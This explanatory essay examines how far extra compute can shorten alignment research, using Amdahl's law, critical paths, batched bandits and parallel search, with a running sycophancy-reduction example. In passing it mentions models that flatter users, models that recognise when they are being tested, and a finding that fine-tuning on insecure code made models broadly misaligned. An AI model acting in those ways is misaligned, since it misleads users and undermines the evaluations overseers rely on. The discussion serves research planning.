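# Running alignment experiments in parallel: how far compute can replace calendar time

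## What it means to trade compute for time in alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it now consists of experiments on AI models, and a laboratory with more computers can run more of them at once. The laboratory may not get its answers any sooner, though, because researchers can't design some experiments until an earlier one has finished. Extra computers help a great deal when experiments can start together, but may hardly help when each one has to wait for the last.

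Definitions of alignment vary a little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as the propensity of an AI system "to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values, or norms". They leave open whether those intentions are the developer's, the user's or society's. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants, defines alignment as the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, with the current emphasis on behaviour. That emphasis makes sense because behaviour is what researchers can most easily observe. One well-known behavioural failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong.

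### The parts of an experiment

In an alignment experiment, a researcher asks a question, trains or tests a model, measures the result, and interprets the measurement. For example, the researcher might ask whether training a model on examples of polite disagreement will make it flatter people less.

The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers in response to examples. For a large model, the first and most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A small question about flattery doesn't justify that much computation, so the researcher instead fine-tunes an existing model,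 which means training it a little further on examples made for the purpose. Fine-tuning can be quick. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose models small enough that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

For the measurement the researcher needs a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score. It might consist of 500 questions in which a user confidently states something false, and the score might be the share of those users whom the model corrects. Say the score climbs from 40 to 80 percent. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to contradict everybody. A further test, with users who are right, would separate the two, and a researcher who hadn't foreseen the problem has to go back and run one. (Benchmarks have wider troubles too. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, their results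 often fail to carry over to real use, and some models have begun to show signs of recognising a test when they meet one.)

Every training run also has hyperparameters, which are settings that a person picks and the model does not learn. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the standard example of the learning rate, which controls how strongly each update changes the weights. Training takes too long at a very low rate and often fails to settle at a very high one. In the sycophancy experiment, another hyperparameter is the share of training examples that contain polite disagreement. A researcher who trains one model at 5 percent, another at 10 percent, and so on up to 50 percent is running a sweep, a set of runs that differ only in chosen settings.

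Sweeps grow fast because a fair comparison may need more than one setting to vary. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for engineers, separates the setting under investigation from "nuisance" settings, whose best values change with it. The learning rate is usually a nuisance setting. Trying five learning rates at each of the ten shares turns ten runs into 50, all of which can still start at the same time.

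In an ablation, the researcher removes one component, retrains, and measures how much worse the result is. In the example from Google's glossary, a classifier with ten input features reaches 88 percent precision, but only 55 percent without one of them, so that feature probably mattered. A researcher can run a separate ablation for each component of a training recipe in parallel, but only once the recipe exists.

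### Ten runs together, ten runs in a row

Compute is the amount of computation used, measured here in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Calendar time is the time between starting a piece of research and having its result, however many machines are running. If the sycophancy sweep is cut back to ten runs, one for each share, and each run takes two hours on a single GPU, the sweep uses 20 GPU-hours. The runs take 20 hours one after another on one GPU, or two hours in parallel on ten GPUs, for the same compute.

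Suppose instead that after each run the researcher reads the conversations in which the model still gave in to the user, and writes the next batch of training examples to address those failures. The researcher cannot write the fourth batch until the third run has finished. This is serial dependence, where one step cannot start or be designed until another is complete. The experiment uses the same amount of compute as before, but a thousand GPUs would finish it no sooner than one.

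| | Compute | Calendar time on 1 GPU | on 10 GPUs | on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs, all settings chosen in advance | 20 GPU-hours | 20 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Ten runs, each designed from the last result | 20 GPU-hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |

A round is a set of experiments that start together, before anyone has seen any of their results. The sweep takes one round and the chain takes ten.

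Real projects fall somewhere between, and it isn't always obvious in advance where. If the best score in the sweep comes at 50 percent, the highest share on the list, an even higher share might do better. Google advises widening the range in that case and running another set, which turns a one-round project of two hours into a two-round project of four. Google's whole recommended procedure is a loop of picking a goal for the next round, designing the round, learning from the results, and deciding whether to adopt the change.

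Compute can also remove a dependence between runs that looked firm. Suppose a researcher tries a learning rate of 0.01, decides it is too high, and then tries 0.003. With enough GPUs, they could have tried both at once, along with thirty other values, and kept the best. Google's *Quasi-random search* gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute this takes. It reports that an adaptive method, which picks later settings based on earlier results, is very hard pressed to beat a spread of settings fixed in advance if the fixed spread has twice the budget, especially when many runs go in parallel. Google calls the evidence anecdotal and concedes that there are exceptions. Even so, doubling the compute to turn many rounds into one is a good trade for anyone short of time. This only works if the researcher can list the options beforehand, which is possible for learning rates because they are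 numbers in a known range, but not for the fourth batch of examples, which responds to failures that nobody has seen yet.

The table also leaves out the researcher's time. Someone who reads each result the next morning and launches one run a day will need ten working days for the chain, during which the GPU is busy for only 20 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described much the same loop of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking that the fix holds up in new situations, with human researcher time as the bottleneck. An AI agent that read each result and wrote the next batch within minutes would bring the ten days back towards 20 hours without running any two steps in parallel. This also uses compute to save time. It is easy to confuse with putting ten runs on ten machines, since both raise the computing bill, but it removes the delay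 between the end of one run and the start of the next.

### Empirical and conceptual research

So far we have taken the question and the benchmark as given, but someone had to decide that sycophancy was worth reducing and that correcting false statements was a fair measure of it.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, draws the line about there. Empirical alignment research is the design and running of experiments for a given notion of the aim. Conceptual alignment research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt puts the design of benchmarks on the conceptual side, while granting that in current practice it is tightly bound up with the experiments and is often the hardest part of them. (There is also what Cotton-Barratt calls direct alignment work, which is the engineering job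 of making a particular system better aligned, for instance by auditing its training data.)

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be checked. Carlsmith calls research conceptual if neither an experiment nor a mathematical proof can settle whether it is right when someone needs to know, so people can only think about it and argue. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual in this sense because it made predictions that physicists could test. Carlsmith's empirical examples include the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models fine-tuned on insecure code become notably misaligned. The conceptual examples include a 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of the risks from learned optimization, and attempts to formalise what an agent is.

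Conceptual and empirical work overlap in practice. Carlsmith notes that some conceptual questions become testable as models improve. A LessWrong commenter argued that ordinary science depends far more on conceptual progress than Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* allows, and gave the example of looking up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and finding very different numbers.

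The distinction between empirical and conceptual work matters here because the advantages of empirical work are largely computational. Carlsmith notes that researchers can test hypotheses about AI models "at computer-speeds", whereas a biologist has to wait for physical processes. The experiments also often need much less compute than those in capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, though this advantage could vanish quickly if pre-training itself turned out to cause the trouble. A conceptual question has no obvious experiment to run on a second GPU. Compute can still run AI systems that think about the question, and Carlsmith allows that conceptual work might even be easier to automate, since it doesn't have to wait for experiments. But someone then has to judge whether the thinking is good, and people have a weak record of doing that in fields such as philosophy and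 futurism.

### Two claims about the same work

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that thousands of AI agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. In 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research nonprofit, wrote that the bottleneck is serial rather than parallel alignment labour.

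The agents in the Anthropic claim are automated alignment researchers (AARs), which propose, run and interpret experiments without step-by-step human direction. In the project behind the claim, nine of them worked for five days, or about 800 agent-hours. Splitting those hours among 2,000 agents would give each one 24 minutes, but a single fine-tuning run in that project could take most of two hours. The nine agents also read one another's findings on a shared forum as they worked, and 2,000 agents who all stopped after 24 minutes would have had little to read. The claim therefore depends heavily on the qualifier "in principle". It could still hold, because much of the saving would come from replacing slow human steps. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also raises the possibility that volume makes up for a lack of research taste, since an agent that can easily try everything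 has less need to guess well.

The two claims are partly about different work. Wen and colleagues chose a problem with a single score that a computer can calculate, and Anthropic says that most alignment problems are not so neat. Soares was thinking mostly of theory and of finding the right concepts. Their views are closer on what work remains once experiments are easy to run. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations, which counts as conceptual work in Cotton-Barratt's scheme. The two sides still disagree about whether more agents can speed up this remaining work or whether it will take years regardless.

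Anyone who has to divide up a computing budget before a deadline needs some estimate of how far compute can replace time. The deadline might be the release of a model, or the point at which AI systems take over most AI research. In a July 2026 statement, which Clark reprinted in full, signatories from the major Western AI laboratories said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Carlsmith lists too little time and too little compute among the ways alignment research could fail even with AI systems good enough to do it. If compute can replace time, a laboratory can make up for a late start by spending heavily on compute at the end.

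If each step in the ten-run example takes two weeks and the deadline is ten weeks away, when the laboratory must start depends on whether the steps can run in parallel. If they can, it could wait until week eight and still finish. If each step depends on the last, the project needs 20 weeks, so the laboratory should have started ten weeks ago and will complete only five steps by the deadline, however much it spends. Conversely, a laboratory convinced that everything important is serial might leave GPUs idle when one large sweep would settle some of its open questions.

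"Parallel" and "serial" are also too coarse for the decision, because several different things can hold up a project that has all the compute it wants:

- Steps may depend on one another, as the ten batches of examples do. The longest such chain sets the shortest possible duration of the project.
- Feedback between rounds is worth something even where no step strictly requires it. A researcher can skip it by running everything at once, and pays in runs that earlier results would have ruled out.
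- A single experiment has a minimum length, and while it runs the other 999 GPUs can't help the person waiting for its result.
- Researchers working at the same time may do the same work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that doubling the inputs to a factory at least doubles its goods, while two research teams may produce the same paper twice, and the second copy is mostly worthless.
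- Insights build on earlier insights. Until it occurs to someone that a model can raise its score by contradicting everybody, no one will think to test for it, and there is no list of such thoughts to hand out to a thousand agents in advance.

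## Amdahl's law and the longest chain of dependent steps

Suppose an alignment project would take one researcher 100 weeks. Twenty of those weeks go on steps that have to happen in sequence, such as settling what to measure and then picking a method based on the results. The other 80 go on training runs and tests that could all happen at the same time. If the laboratory splits those runs and tests among ten streams of work, each a researcher or an AI agent with the computers they need, the 80 weeks fall to eight. The project then takes 28 weeks, a speed-up of 3.6. With a hundred streams it takes 20.8 weeks, a speed-up of 4.8. The speed-up never reaches 5, however many streams there are, because the sequential steps still take 20 weeks.

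This is Amdahl's law, and the general formula takes only a few lines to derive. Set the original calendar time to 1 and write s for the serial fraction, the share of that time spent on steps that nobody can run side by side. With N streams, the serial steps still take s. The remaining 1 − s splits evenly and takes (1 − s)/N. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

S(N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

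As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s, which is 5 when s is 0.2. The first extra streams provide most of the benefit. In the example, the first nine save 72 weeks and the next ninety save about seven.

Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, made the argument without an equation. By Amdahl's count, about 40 percent of executed instructions were data-management "housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so parallel processors could run at most five to seven times as fast as a single one. (A serial fraction of 20 percent gives a ceiling of 5, and 14 percent gives 7.) Amdahl was arguing for faster single processors, and thought that effort spent on parallel machines would be wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

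Real projects often speed up less than Amdahl's law predicts, because the law assumes that the parallel work splits perfectly and that coordination takes no time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts the law to teams of AI agents by adding a term for how efficiently they coordinate, and any value below 100 percent lowers the speed-up below Amdahl's figure. Economists tend to fold such losses into a single exponent on the number of researchers. A project can also speed up more than the law predicts if other work continues during the serial steps, since the law assumes that it stops.

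### Work and critical path

Few computations split neatly into a serial part and a parallel part, as Leiserson points out in *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, and the same goes for research. A fuller description lists every step, how long it takes and which steps it has to wait for. Here is a small research programme on sycophancy in that form, with durations in weeks:

```
benchmark (2) ──┐                                        ┌── 6 ablations (1 each) ──┐
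                ├── 10 sweep runs (1 each) ── pick (1) ──┤                          ├── write-up (1)
examples (2) ───┘                                        └── larger model (3) ──────┘
```

One person writes the benchmark while another writes the training examples. The ten sweep runs can't start until both are done. The team then spends a week reading the results and picking a recipe. Six ablations of that recipe can run alongside a three-week test of it on a larger model. The write-up has to wait for all of this to finish.

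The total work, summed over all the steps, is 25 weeks. The critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps, takes 8 weeks: the benchmark (2 weeks), one sweep run (1), the choice of recipe (1), the larger-model test (3) and the write-up (1).

Each stream does at most one week of work per week, so N streams need at least 25/N weeks. The steps on the critical path take eight weeks, even if every other step takes no time. The programme therefore takes at least 25/N weeks or eight weeks, whichever is longer.

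| Streams | Work divided by streams (weeks) | Critical path (weeks) | Best schedule (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 8 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 8 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 8 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 8 | 8 | 3.1 |

Four streams take ten weeks rather than eight because they need three weeks to finish the ten sweep runs. Adding streams beyond ten does not shorten the schedule. The maximum speed-up is the total work divided by the length of the critical path, here 25/8, or about 3.1.

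Clever scheduling can't add much. Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, gives a short proof that a team that never leaves a stream idle while a step is ready to start will take at most twice as long as the best possible schedule. Speeding up a step on the critical path can do more. If the larger-model test took one week instead of three, the whole programme would take six weeks instead of eight. Cutting the ablations from a week to an hour would leave the total at eight weeks, because they aren't on the critical path.

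### How a single serial fraction can mislead

The most this programme can be sped up is 3.1 times, a limit set by its longest chain of dependent steps. Applying Amdahl's law only to the steps that must run alone gives a limit of 12.5, which is too high. Those steps, picking the recipe and writing up, take two of the 25 weeks, or 8 percent. This calculation leaves out the larger-model test, which can run alongside the ablations but still holds up the write-up for three weeks.

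Gunther (2011), in *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds*, finds the same gap in an example of Leiserson's with 18 steps of equal length and a longest chain of nine. Gunther counts four steps that run alone, which gives an Amdahl ceiling of 18/4, or 4.5, when the real limit is 18/9, or 2. (Gunther's own level-by-level tally seems to show five such steps. That would make the ceiling 3.6, still far too high.)

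Amdahl's formula gives the right ceiling on speed-up if its serial fraction, s, is the critical path divided by the total work, which is 32 percent for the sycophancy programme. With too few streams to reach that ceiling, the formula gives only a lower bound. Kim (2011), in *Speedup Versus Efficiency in Parallel Systems*, sets out a theorem by Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska that gives bounds in both directions. If A is the total work divided by the critical path, the speed-up on N processors is at least NA/(N + A − 1), which is Amdahl's formula with s = 1/A, and at most the smaller of N and A.

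The gap between floor and ceiling can be wide. Suppose the 100-week project, with its 20 weeks in sequence, has five streams. If those 20 weeks must finish before anything else can begin, the project takes 20 + 80/5 = 36 weeks. If the other work can run at the same time, one stream follows the chain while four share the remaining 80 weeks, and the project takes 20 weeks. The speed-up is therefore either 2.8 or 5, with the same serial fraction and number of streams. A laboratory that knows its dependency graph can get a better estimate from the graph than from the formula, which is meant for cases where only timings are available.

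### A measurement on one, two and four GPUs

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, built a team of AI agents that propose, criticise and run experiments, and used it to improve the training of a small language model. Each experiment was a five-minute training run on one GPU. They changed only the number of GPUs available to the system. The average time per experiment was 9.7 minutes with one GPU, 6.4 minutes with two (a speed-up of 1.52) and 4.4 minutes with four (a speed-up of 2.18).

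Solving Amdahl's formula for s turns a measured speed-up into a serial fraction:

s = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

For four GPUs, the serial fraction is (0.459 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 28 percent, which limits the speedup to about 3.6 times. Of the original 9.7 minutes, about 2.7 behaved as if they were fixed and 7 shrank as GPUs were added. The two-GPU timing gives a serial fraction of 32 percent and a limit of 3.2 times. The two estimates would agree if one fixed fraction described the system exactly. With only three timings, each an average after five cycles of the agents' work, it is hard to tell whether the difference is meaningful.

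According to Gao and colleagues, the fixed part was the agents' own reasoning and the reading and writing of files, which took as long with four GPUs as with one. They call it a property of the implementation. They expect that asynchronous dispatch, in which each GPU starts the next queued experiment as soon as it is free, would reduce the fixed part, but they have not yet measured by how much. The ceiling of 3.6 therefore applies to this version of the software, not to AI research agents in general.

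The timing also measures how many experiments finish in an hour. A result arrives every 4.4 minutes on average, but each run still takes five minutes. An agent that needs a particular result before designing the next experiment therefore gains much less from the extra GPUs than 2.18 suggests.

### Larger questions in the same time

The best-known reply to Amdahl is Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three engineering simulations, with serial parts of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for those serial parts, but the group reported 1,016, 1,020 and 1,021.

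Gustafson's explanation was that people with a bigger computer seldom run the same problem on it. They use a finer grid or more time steps, until the job again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the serial part (loading the program, for example) stays about the same size. So Gustafson held the running time fixed and let the problem grow. Let s′ be the share of time that the parallel machine spends on serial steps. A single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N units of time to do what N processors do in one, which gives the scaled speed-up:

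N + (1 − N)s′

With 1,024 processors and an s′ of 0.4 percent, this comes to 1,020.

Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws agree when they describe the same job. On a single processor, the enlarged simulation would run for so long that its serial steps would take less than one part in 100,000 of the time. With that fraction, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 1,020. Amdahl's law is about finishing a given job sooner, while Gustafson's is about doing a bigger job in the time available.

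Suppose the laboratory keeps the 100-week project on its original schedule but runs a hundred streams during the 80 parallel weeks. It then completes 20 + 8,000 weeks of work, a scaled speed-up of about 80. It could test a hundred times as many settings, or repeat each result on many models, which could easily make the findings more trustworthy. But if the laboratory needed the original answer by week ten, it is no better off. The extra experiments save calendar time only where they make a later round unnecessary, as when a wide sweep finds the best setting the first time.

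### Shortening the serial part

The serial fraction in Amdahl's law depends on how people do the work now, and they may find a better way. With ten streams, the 100-week project takes 28 weeks. Doubling the streams reduces that to 24 weeks, while halving the serial steps instead reduces it to 18. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* reaches the same conclusion for AI agents, that making serial steps parallel and reducing coordination overhead helps far more than adding agents.

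Doing the serial steps faster also works. If an AI agent could do the 20 weeks of deciding and choosing in two, the project would take ten weeks with ten streams, and the maximum speedup would rise from 5 to 50. Amdahl acknowledged in 1967 that it was hard to foresee how anyone would get past the current bottlenecks in a sequential computer, but he added that engineers had got past each of the earlier ones.

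Some steps are done one after another only out of habit. A clerk adding up a million numbers goes down the column one at a time, so each subtotal depends on the one before. But Westrick's lecture notes show how to split the column in half repeatedly, add the pieces separately and then combine them. With enough helpers, this takes about 20 rounds of addition and barely any extra work. AI research agents have also worked serially when they didn't need to. *AIRA_2* (2026) addresses a bottleneck that its predecessor's developers had identified, in which an agent used one GPU and waited for each experiment to end before starting another. *AIRA_2* instead has several agents explore at once without waiting for one another.

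Other dependencies can be removed only by doing extra work. In the sycophancy programme, the team picks a recipe before testing it on the larger model. It could instead test all ten recipes on the larger model from the third week, alongside the sweep, and discard nine of the results. The programme would then take six weeks instead of eight, but the total work would rise from 25 weeks to 52. That may be worthwhile before a deadline. But the number of runs multiplies with each further choice the team wants to cover in advance. If every choice has ten options, covering two successive choices takes 100 runs, and covering ten takes ten billion.

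### Problems that are serial in principle

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) formalize this distinction in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They argue that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more sequential computation, and that more parallel computation can't replace it. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total effort may be the same, but many blanks in the easy puzzles can be filled independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

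They define parallel problems using circuits of simple logic gates arranged in layers, where each layer has to wait for the one before. A problem is parallel if some circuit can solve it with a number of layers that grows very slowly with the size of the input (as a power of its logarithm), without becoming unmanageably wide. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Adding numbers is parallel. One of their serial examples is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. In general, there is no better way to find the state of a cell in the thousandth row than to work through the rows in order.

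Liu and colleagues note that their argument assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. Their results concern the worst case, so many instances that come up in practice may have shortcuts. Even when an exact answer can't be computed in parallel, a good enough approximation may be. A computer can also guess, by generating many complete sequences at random and checking them all at once, but the number it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, which is the ten-billion-run problem again.

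If its one assumption holds, the theory shows that there are chains of dependent steps that no practical amount of hardware can greatly shorten. It doesn't show that alignment research contains such chains. A research project isn't a fixed problem with a fixed input, and researchers who get stuck on a long chain can often ask a coarser question.

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that it does. Liang models a task as a list of decisions. An AI agent can handle the routine ones, but a fraction ν are novel, meaning the agent can't predict what the human in charge would want, so the human has to specify them. Checking and correcting the agent's work also takes human time in proportion to the size of the task. Human effort is therefore proportional to the number of decisions. Better agents lower the effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. Liang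 treats ν as the equivalent of the serial fraction in Amdahl's law.

Liang applies this to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90 percent of scientific labour is routine and 10 percent is insight that has to come in sequence, the ceiling is a tenfold speed-up, which turns a century into a decade. (Five years would need a serial fraction of 5 percent. The 90/10 split is an illustration, and Liang offers no measurement of it.)

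Treating ν as a serial fraction is problematic, though, because the model assumes that the decisions are roughly independent of one another. The novel decisions require a lot of human labour, but the model doesn't require them to be made one after another, so several people can share them. They do so in Liang's extension of the model to organisations. In its example without AI, a task that would take one person about 5,000 units of time takes a team of 100 people 100 units, half of which is spent on coordination.

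The claim that insight is serial needs a separate argument. Liang also argues that discovery is cumulative, so each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the one before. This claim about the dependency graph is plausible for some research and doubtful for the rest. The ten successive batches of training examples depend on one another in this way, but two laboratories working on different causes of sycophancy may never need each other's results.

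Liang names several things that would make the model wrong. Liang thinks the most likely is an AI system that learns during a task, so that fewer decisions are novel as the work goes on. Automatic checks such as proofs or software tests could remove much of the human effort of verification, but not the effort of deciding what to aim for. Insights that in principle have to come one after another can still come faster. Liang notes that a system that thought a hundred times as fast as a human researcher could get through a year of them in a few days, but that this gain would come from the speed of each step, not from running more copies of the system.

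## When the next experiment depends on the last result

Researchers could often launch the next experiment today but prefer to wait for a result that will help them choose a better one. A dependency graph doesn't capture this preference, because it only shows whether one step has to wait for another. Adaptivity means choosing later experiments based on earlier results, and the number of rounds measures it. The sycophancy sweep has no adaptivity because it runs in one round, and the ten-run chain is fully adaptive.

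A laboratory with spare compute can often cut the number of rounds by running more experiments in each. How many more it needs depends on the problem. A few times as many is enough for some problems, but for others even a million times as many would hardly reduce the number of rounds.

### Finding a threshold among a million settings

Suppose a team has a million training examples of polite disagreement, in a fixed order, and wants to find the smallest number that stops a model from flattering its users. In each experiment, the team trains the model on the first n examples and tests it for flattery, which takes a day. Assume the test is never wrong and extra examples never bring the flattery back, so there is a single threshold.

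With one experiment a day, the team starts in the middle of the range by training a model on 500,000 examples. If that model still flatters people, the threshold is in the upper half of the range. Otherwise, it is in the lower half. Each day halves the number of candidates, so 20 days are enough to search a million of them (2^20 is 1,048,576).

Each day, ten experiments spaced evenly across the remaining range divide it into 11 parts, and the results show which part contains the threshold. Narrowing the range to a single setting takes six days, since 11 to the power 6 is about 1.8 million and 11 to the power 5 is only 161,051. A thousand experiments a day divide the range into 1,001 parts, and 1,001 squared is just over a million, so two days are enough. With n settings and p experiments per round, the number of rounds is log n / log(p + 1), rounded up.

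| Experiments per round | Rounds | Experiments in total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 3.3 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 20 |

Running 2,000 experiments instead of 20, a hundredfold increase, makes the work ten times faster. The first days saved require far fewer extra experiments than the last. Tripling the original 20 experiments removes 14 of the 20 days, while getting from two days to one takes 500 times as many experiments.

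Snir (1985) studied the same problem in *On Parallel Searching*, with many processors searching a sorted table of n entries at once. Snir proved that if all p processors can read the same memory cell simultaneously, about log n / log p steps are enough. If they can't, the search needs something like log n − log p steps. For a million entries and a thousand processors, that is roughly ten steps rather than two, ignoring constant factors. A research team has a similar reason to make sure everyone sees all of a round's results before the next round begins.

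A noisy test would mostly require more compute rather than more days, because the team can run the repeats side by side. The assumption of a single threshold matters more. If flattery came and went unpredictably as the number of examples grew, the team could infer nothing about 250,000 examples from the result at 500,000. They would have to try every setting, and would have no reason to wait for one result before starting the next test.

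### Running every branch at once

Speculative running also explains why a thousand experiments a day work so well. It means launching an experiment for every possible outcome of the one before. On the first day, the team knows that the second experiment will be at either 250,000 or 750,000 examples, depending on the first result, so it can run both without waiting and ignore the one it doesn't need. Ten levels of halving take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments, which is about one day's worth.

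Most experiments have more than two interesting outcomes, which makes the number of experiments grow faster with each step. With five dependent steps and three possible outcomes each, the team runs one version of the first experiment, three of the second, then 9, 27 and 81, for a total of 121 experiments instead of 5. Run in parallel, they all finish in the time of one. The team then keeps the five that match the actual results and discards the other 116. This is five times faster but uses about 24 times the compute, and a sixth step would raise the total to 364 experiments.

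The team doesn't have to cover all five steps in one round. If it covers three steps in the first round and two in the second, it needs 13 + 4 = 17 experiments, so going from five rounds to two takes only 3.4 times the compute. Going from two rounds to one multiplies the compute by about seven again.

Good guesses further reduce the compute that speculation needs. Suppose the team predicts each outcome correctly 80 percent of the time and launches only the five experiments along the predicted path. The first is always useful, the second is useful 80 percent of the time, the third 64 percent, and so on. On average, the team would have run about 3.4 of the five even if it had waited for each result.

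This works only if somebody can design every branch in advance, which is usually possible when the team is tuning settings such as the learning rate. AI agents with many GPUs already run grids of such settings at once. Agents may also make it practical to prepare 121 designs where a person would have given up after ten.

Discovery is different because the important result may be one nobody anticipated. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it more broadly misaligned. A tree of experiments drawn up before that finding would probably have had branches for more or less insecure code, but none for broader misalignment. It could have had a branch for "something else", but nobody could have known which experiment to put there, so more compute would not have helped with that branch.

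### Where a few rounds are nearly enough

Many research questions resemble tuning, and mathematicians have worked out how much feedback helps with one large family of them, called multi-armed bandit problems. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown average payoffs. In the batched version, the results arrive only at the end of each round.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) wrote *Batched Bandit Problems* with clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups and the results from one group affect the design of the next. The paper assumes two treatments whose outcomes are independent from patient to patient, come from fixed distributions, and have limited noise. It measures failure by regret, the total expected shortfall compared with giving every patient the better treatment.

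A two-round trial is the simplest way to see why a few rounds achieve so much. Say there are a million patients, and the first round has t of them, half on each treatment. From t patients, doctors can detect a difference of about 1/√t. They may miss a smaller difference and pick the worse treatment for the rest, but the loss is then at most about 1/√t per patient, or 1,000,000/√t in all. The loss in the first round can be about t, because half of its patients get the worse treatment. The two losses are equal, at about 10,000 each, when t is 10,000.

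A third round lets the doctors start smaller. They can use about 2,700 patients to catch large differences, continue to about 139,000 in the second round if the result is unclear, and then commit. With T patients and M rounds, the worst-case regret grows as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

| Rounds | Worst-case regret for a million patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
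| A million (full feedback) | 1,000 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the pattern is reliable. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of options and proved that no method can do much better with the same number of rounds. They also found that choosing the size of each round based on earlier results hardly helps.

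The worst case is a lenient standard, though, because it includes treatments that are almost equally good, where even a fully adaptive method does rather badly. When one option is clearly better, a fully adaptive method finds it quickly, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of T. With M rounds, regret is higher than that by a factor of about T^(1/M), which for a million trials is 1,000 with two rounds, 100 with three and 10 with six. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a simple algorithm that needs only some multiple of log T rounds, after which further feedback improves regret by no more than a constant factor. For a million trials, log T is about 14. "A few rounds" therefore means about four by the worst-case standard and somewhere in the teens by the stricter one, compared with a million for a fully adaptive method.

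Regret is a natural measure when patients suffer from every bad choice, but a laboratory may care only about finding a good option soon. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies k players who search together for an option within some margin ε of the best. If they communicate only once, the best they can do in general is learn √k times as fast as a single player, so a hundred players get a tenfold speed-up. To get the full hundredfold, they have to communicate more often, but the amount of communication grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so each tenfold increase in precision adds the same amount.

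A comparison of ten training recipes for reducing sycophancy fits these assumptions well. The recipes don't change while the team tests them, the scores are noisy, and one recipe's score has no effect on another's. The team could test all ten lightly, drop the clearly bad ones, and test the rest much more heavily. Three or four rounds of this would probably work almost as well as reading every score as it arrived. The theorems require a complete list of options at the start, so they stop applying once somebody reads the transcripts and thinks of an eleventh recipe.

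### Where a million queries barely help

Researchers may not be able to list the experiments in advance. When they adjust thousands of numbers at once, as in training a neural network, they often know only which small changes would improve the result from the current settings.

Researchers in optimization study a simplified version of this problem. The aim is to find the lowest point of a function of d variables inside a ball. The function is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped with no false bottoms. It can have sharp creases, but its slope is limited. A query at any point returns the function's height there and its gradient, the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent makes one query, takes a step downhill and repeats.

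Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* that making many queries in each round, as many as any fixed power of the dimension d, barely helps for up to about √d rounds. Within that limit, no algorithm, even a randomized one, does significantly better on every non-smooth convex function than gradient descent, which makes one query per round.

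The core of the proof goes back to Nemirovski, who introduced the parallel version of the problem in 1994. In alignment terms, one could picture the height of the function as the severity of a model's worst failure. There are N possible failures, each with its own hidden direction, all at right angles to one another. The function is

f(x) = the largest of (vᵢ · x − iγ), for i from 1 to N

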